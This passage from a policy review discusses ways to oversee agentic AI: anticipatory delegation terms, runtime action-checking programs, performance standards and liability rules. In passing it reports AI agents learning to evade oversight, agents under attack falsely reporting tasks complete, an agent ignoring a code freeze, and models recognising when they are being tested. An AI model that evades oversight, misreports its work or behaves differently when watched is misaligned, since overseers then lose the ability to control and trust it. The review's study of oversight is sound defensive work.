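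The developer is also the only company that can deal with some problems at their source. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results, may teach an agent to evade oversight. A hospital that uses the agent cannot see or change that training.

The costs would include engineering work, storage for records and support for customers' very different systems. These would be harder for a small developer to bear than for a large one. More detailed disclosure could also reveal trade secrets or help attackers.

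Teichmann's point about context is the obvious objection, since a developer that doesn't know what an agent is deleting can't decide whether the deletion is safe. The reply is that the developer would supply a way to stop the agent and someone else would decide when to use it. OpenAI's Control Room shows that a company can build this for its own research jobs, though stopping one agent inside a customer's product remains harder. Closer tracking would help, but it would also show developers more of what their customers do, which a hospital has good reason to resist.

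### Setting limits before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, think the best time to oversee an agent is before it starts. The agent saves no time if a person reviews every action, and if the person reviews only the overall pattern, the harm may be done by the time the pattern is visible.

In one example, an agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour for the head of a research group. It turns down meetings when the diary is full, and each refusal is sensible. After a week, most of the refusals have gone to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group cares about supervising students and would never have agreed to this, but the pattern was not visible in any single refusal.

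Baum and colleagues propose that the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, write down the terms of the delegation in advance. The terms would cover:

- the agent's purposes, and which comes first when they conflict;
- the tools, data and contacts it may use, and for what;
- considerations for cases that the rules don't settle, such as the importance of students;
- the conditions under which it must stop and ask, such as high uncertainty or an unfamiliar kind of request.

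The principal then repeatedly inspects what the agent did and revises the terms. The software must be able to represent the terms as reasons with exceptions instead of a flat list of rules, keep records that a person can check against the terms, and apply changes promptly. It must also enforce the terms through the model's training, limits inside the agent and barriers outside it. Written terms without enforcement do not count, as Lemkin's code freeze illustrates.

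In the language of the AI Act, the deployer would write and revise the terms, and the provider would build software that can follow them. Baum and colleagues argue that this fits Article 14, because readable records help people monitor the system, and triggers for asking and stopping help them intervene. They leave open whether a deployer who writes detailed terms might modify the system enough to become its provider under Article 25.

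Under the proposal, the principal owes an explanation for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse. If her terms were adequate and the software ignored them, the provider must answer for the harm, and sometimes both must give a full account. This is fairer than treating the nearest person as guilty, although an employer or a newspaper may ignore the difference between owing an explanation and deserving blame. The proposal does not settle who should pay compensation.

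Baum and colleagues acknowledge that reading records and revising terms takes regular attention, and they expect a principal without support to fail even if the software is sound. They also concede that documents and review meetings can become just for show, but argue that written reasons and readable records at least make this easier to recognise.

The closest experimental evidence is Yan's study, in which people who wrote standing rules in advance did worse than people who approved each action, mainly because they avoided committing themselves. The study was not a full test, because participants chose among three settings for broad categories and could not revise their rules after seeing the results. Nobody has yet tested whether several rounds of revision would close the gap.

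Cars and insulin pumps provide better evidence that limits set in advance can work. Experts write those limits once for thousands of identical products and test them before sale, whereas an office worker using general-purpose AI would have to write her own.

Inspection is also unreliable if it depends on the agent's own account. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which some agents under attack reported a task as complete when the computer's state showed that it wasn't, so the records have to come from another source. They conclude that present systems do not meet their conditions, and argue that if anticipatory oversight is necessary for high-risk agents, companies should postpone those uses. Postponing them would mean giving up any benefits the agents would bring in the meantime.

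### Asking a person only about selected actions

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives three reasons why human approval can't be the only safeguard. A fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, the violation may have happened before the request appears, and an attacker can lead an agent to the approval stage through steps that each look harmless.

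One proposal is for a separate program to check every action before the agent takes it. The program would estimate the probability that the action would break a rule, based on which agent is acting, what it has done so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation. Reading a confidential database and emailing an outsider may each be acceptable, but emailing an outsider just after reading the database may be a leak, so the program could block the email or refer it to a person along with the relevant history.

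Referring only some requests to a person could save a lot of reviewing time. Suppose 50 agents each request approval 20 times an hour. At eight seconds per request, the time Yan's participants spent on each action, reviewing all 1,000 would take one person more than two hours. If the program referred only 5% of them, that person could spend a minute on each and finish in 50 minutes.

The organisation using the agents would have to write the rules, run the program and store the history of every task. It would also have to know which sequences of actions are dangerous, a difficulty that also limits kill-switches. Kaptein and colleagues reply that the program is one layer among several, alongside instructions, access limits and content filters, and they list calibrating risk as an open problem. Two of the three researchers have ties to Kyvvu, a company in this business, and their paper presents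 no experiment.

Yan's study tested a version of this idea by showing some people only the actions that a reviewing model referred to them. They blocked no more of the overreaching actions than people who saw every action, but their prompts didn't include the reason for the referral. Adding the reason and the agent's history is the most plausible improvement, and someone could test it cheaply.

### Judging results instead of overseers

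Regulators can also judge a system by how well it performs and let the company decide what role people play in it. Driverless-vehicle law partly does this already, through the "competent and careful" driver standard in UN Regulation 185, and the FDA took a similar approach to the retinal screening software.

The law professor Matthew Wansley wants regulators to find unreasonable risks of using remote staff before they cause harm, while leaving companies free to choose how to manage them. Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026) gives the abstract of his forthcoming article, which lists risks such as a slow or broken connection, a surge of requests, fatigue, and misunderstanding of the vehicle's situation. The article proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing, which means restricting where vehicles may go during an emergency.

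Simulating a power cut before the San Francisco blackout could have revealed that requests from hundreds of cars would overwhelm the assistants. Geofencing could have kept more cars away from the dark junctions. California's two-minute rule on emergency areas is already a limited form of geofencing.

The argument for flexible rules is that a simple limit, such as a maximum number of cars per assistant, measures the wrong thing, and that a regulator would learn more from a simulated emergency. Regulators would need engineers who can run the audits, and companies would have to show them figures that seven operators refused to give a senator. A critic could object that flexibility leaves weak companies too much room. Senator Markey's office argues that safeguards for remote assistance should be far more rigorous when a vehicle has no safety driver.

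A performance standard is much harder to write for a general-purpose agent, because "competent and careful" means something different for booking rooms than for ranking job applicants. A regulator could write a separate standard for each high-risk use, but would then need many standards. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that some models now recognise when someone is testing them. This makes test results a weaker guide to how the models behave in use, so monitoring after release would have to compensate.

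A pure performance standard might also remove human oversight. If a doctor and a system together do worse than the system alone, as several trials suggest, a hospital could meet the standard more easily by dropping the doctor's review. Patients might be safer on average, but some would lose the explanation and human decision they want.

### Making someone pay

*Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it who design and sell AI products. It argues that injured people now find it hard to recover anything because contract terms limit liability and developers are far removed from victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes some way in this direction by providing for disclosure of evidence and letting courts presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must write it into national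 law by 9 December 2026.

Article 14 requires that a person be able to override a system, but a regulator can't easily see that ability, only that someone was appointed and trained. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a firm selling expert work done with AI could prove its human backup is real by accepting liability, with a promise to pay if the work fails.

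The payment has to be large enough to allow for failures that the client can't prove:

minimum payment = value of the work ÷ probability of proving a failure

If the work is worth €100,000 and the client could prove a failure half the time, the firm must promise €200,000. If the client checks the work with software built on the same model, the two may make the same mistakes, and the chance of proving a failure might drop to 30%. The firm would then have to promise about €333,000.

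The firm may not be able to afford the payment, and insurers began excluding generative AI from some cover in January 2026. Courts in many countries also refuse to enforce payments far above the actual loss. Bauer argues that courts might allow larger payments if they accepted that these protect a legitimate interest in keeping human skills available, but knows of no court that has done so.
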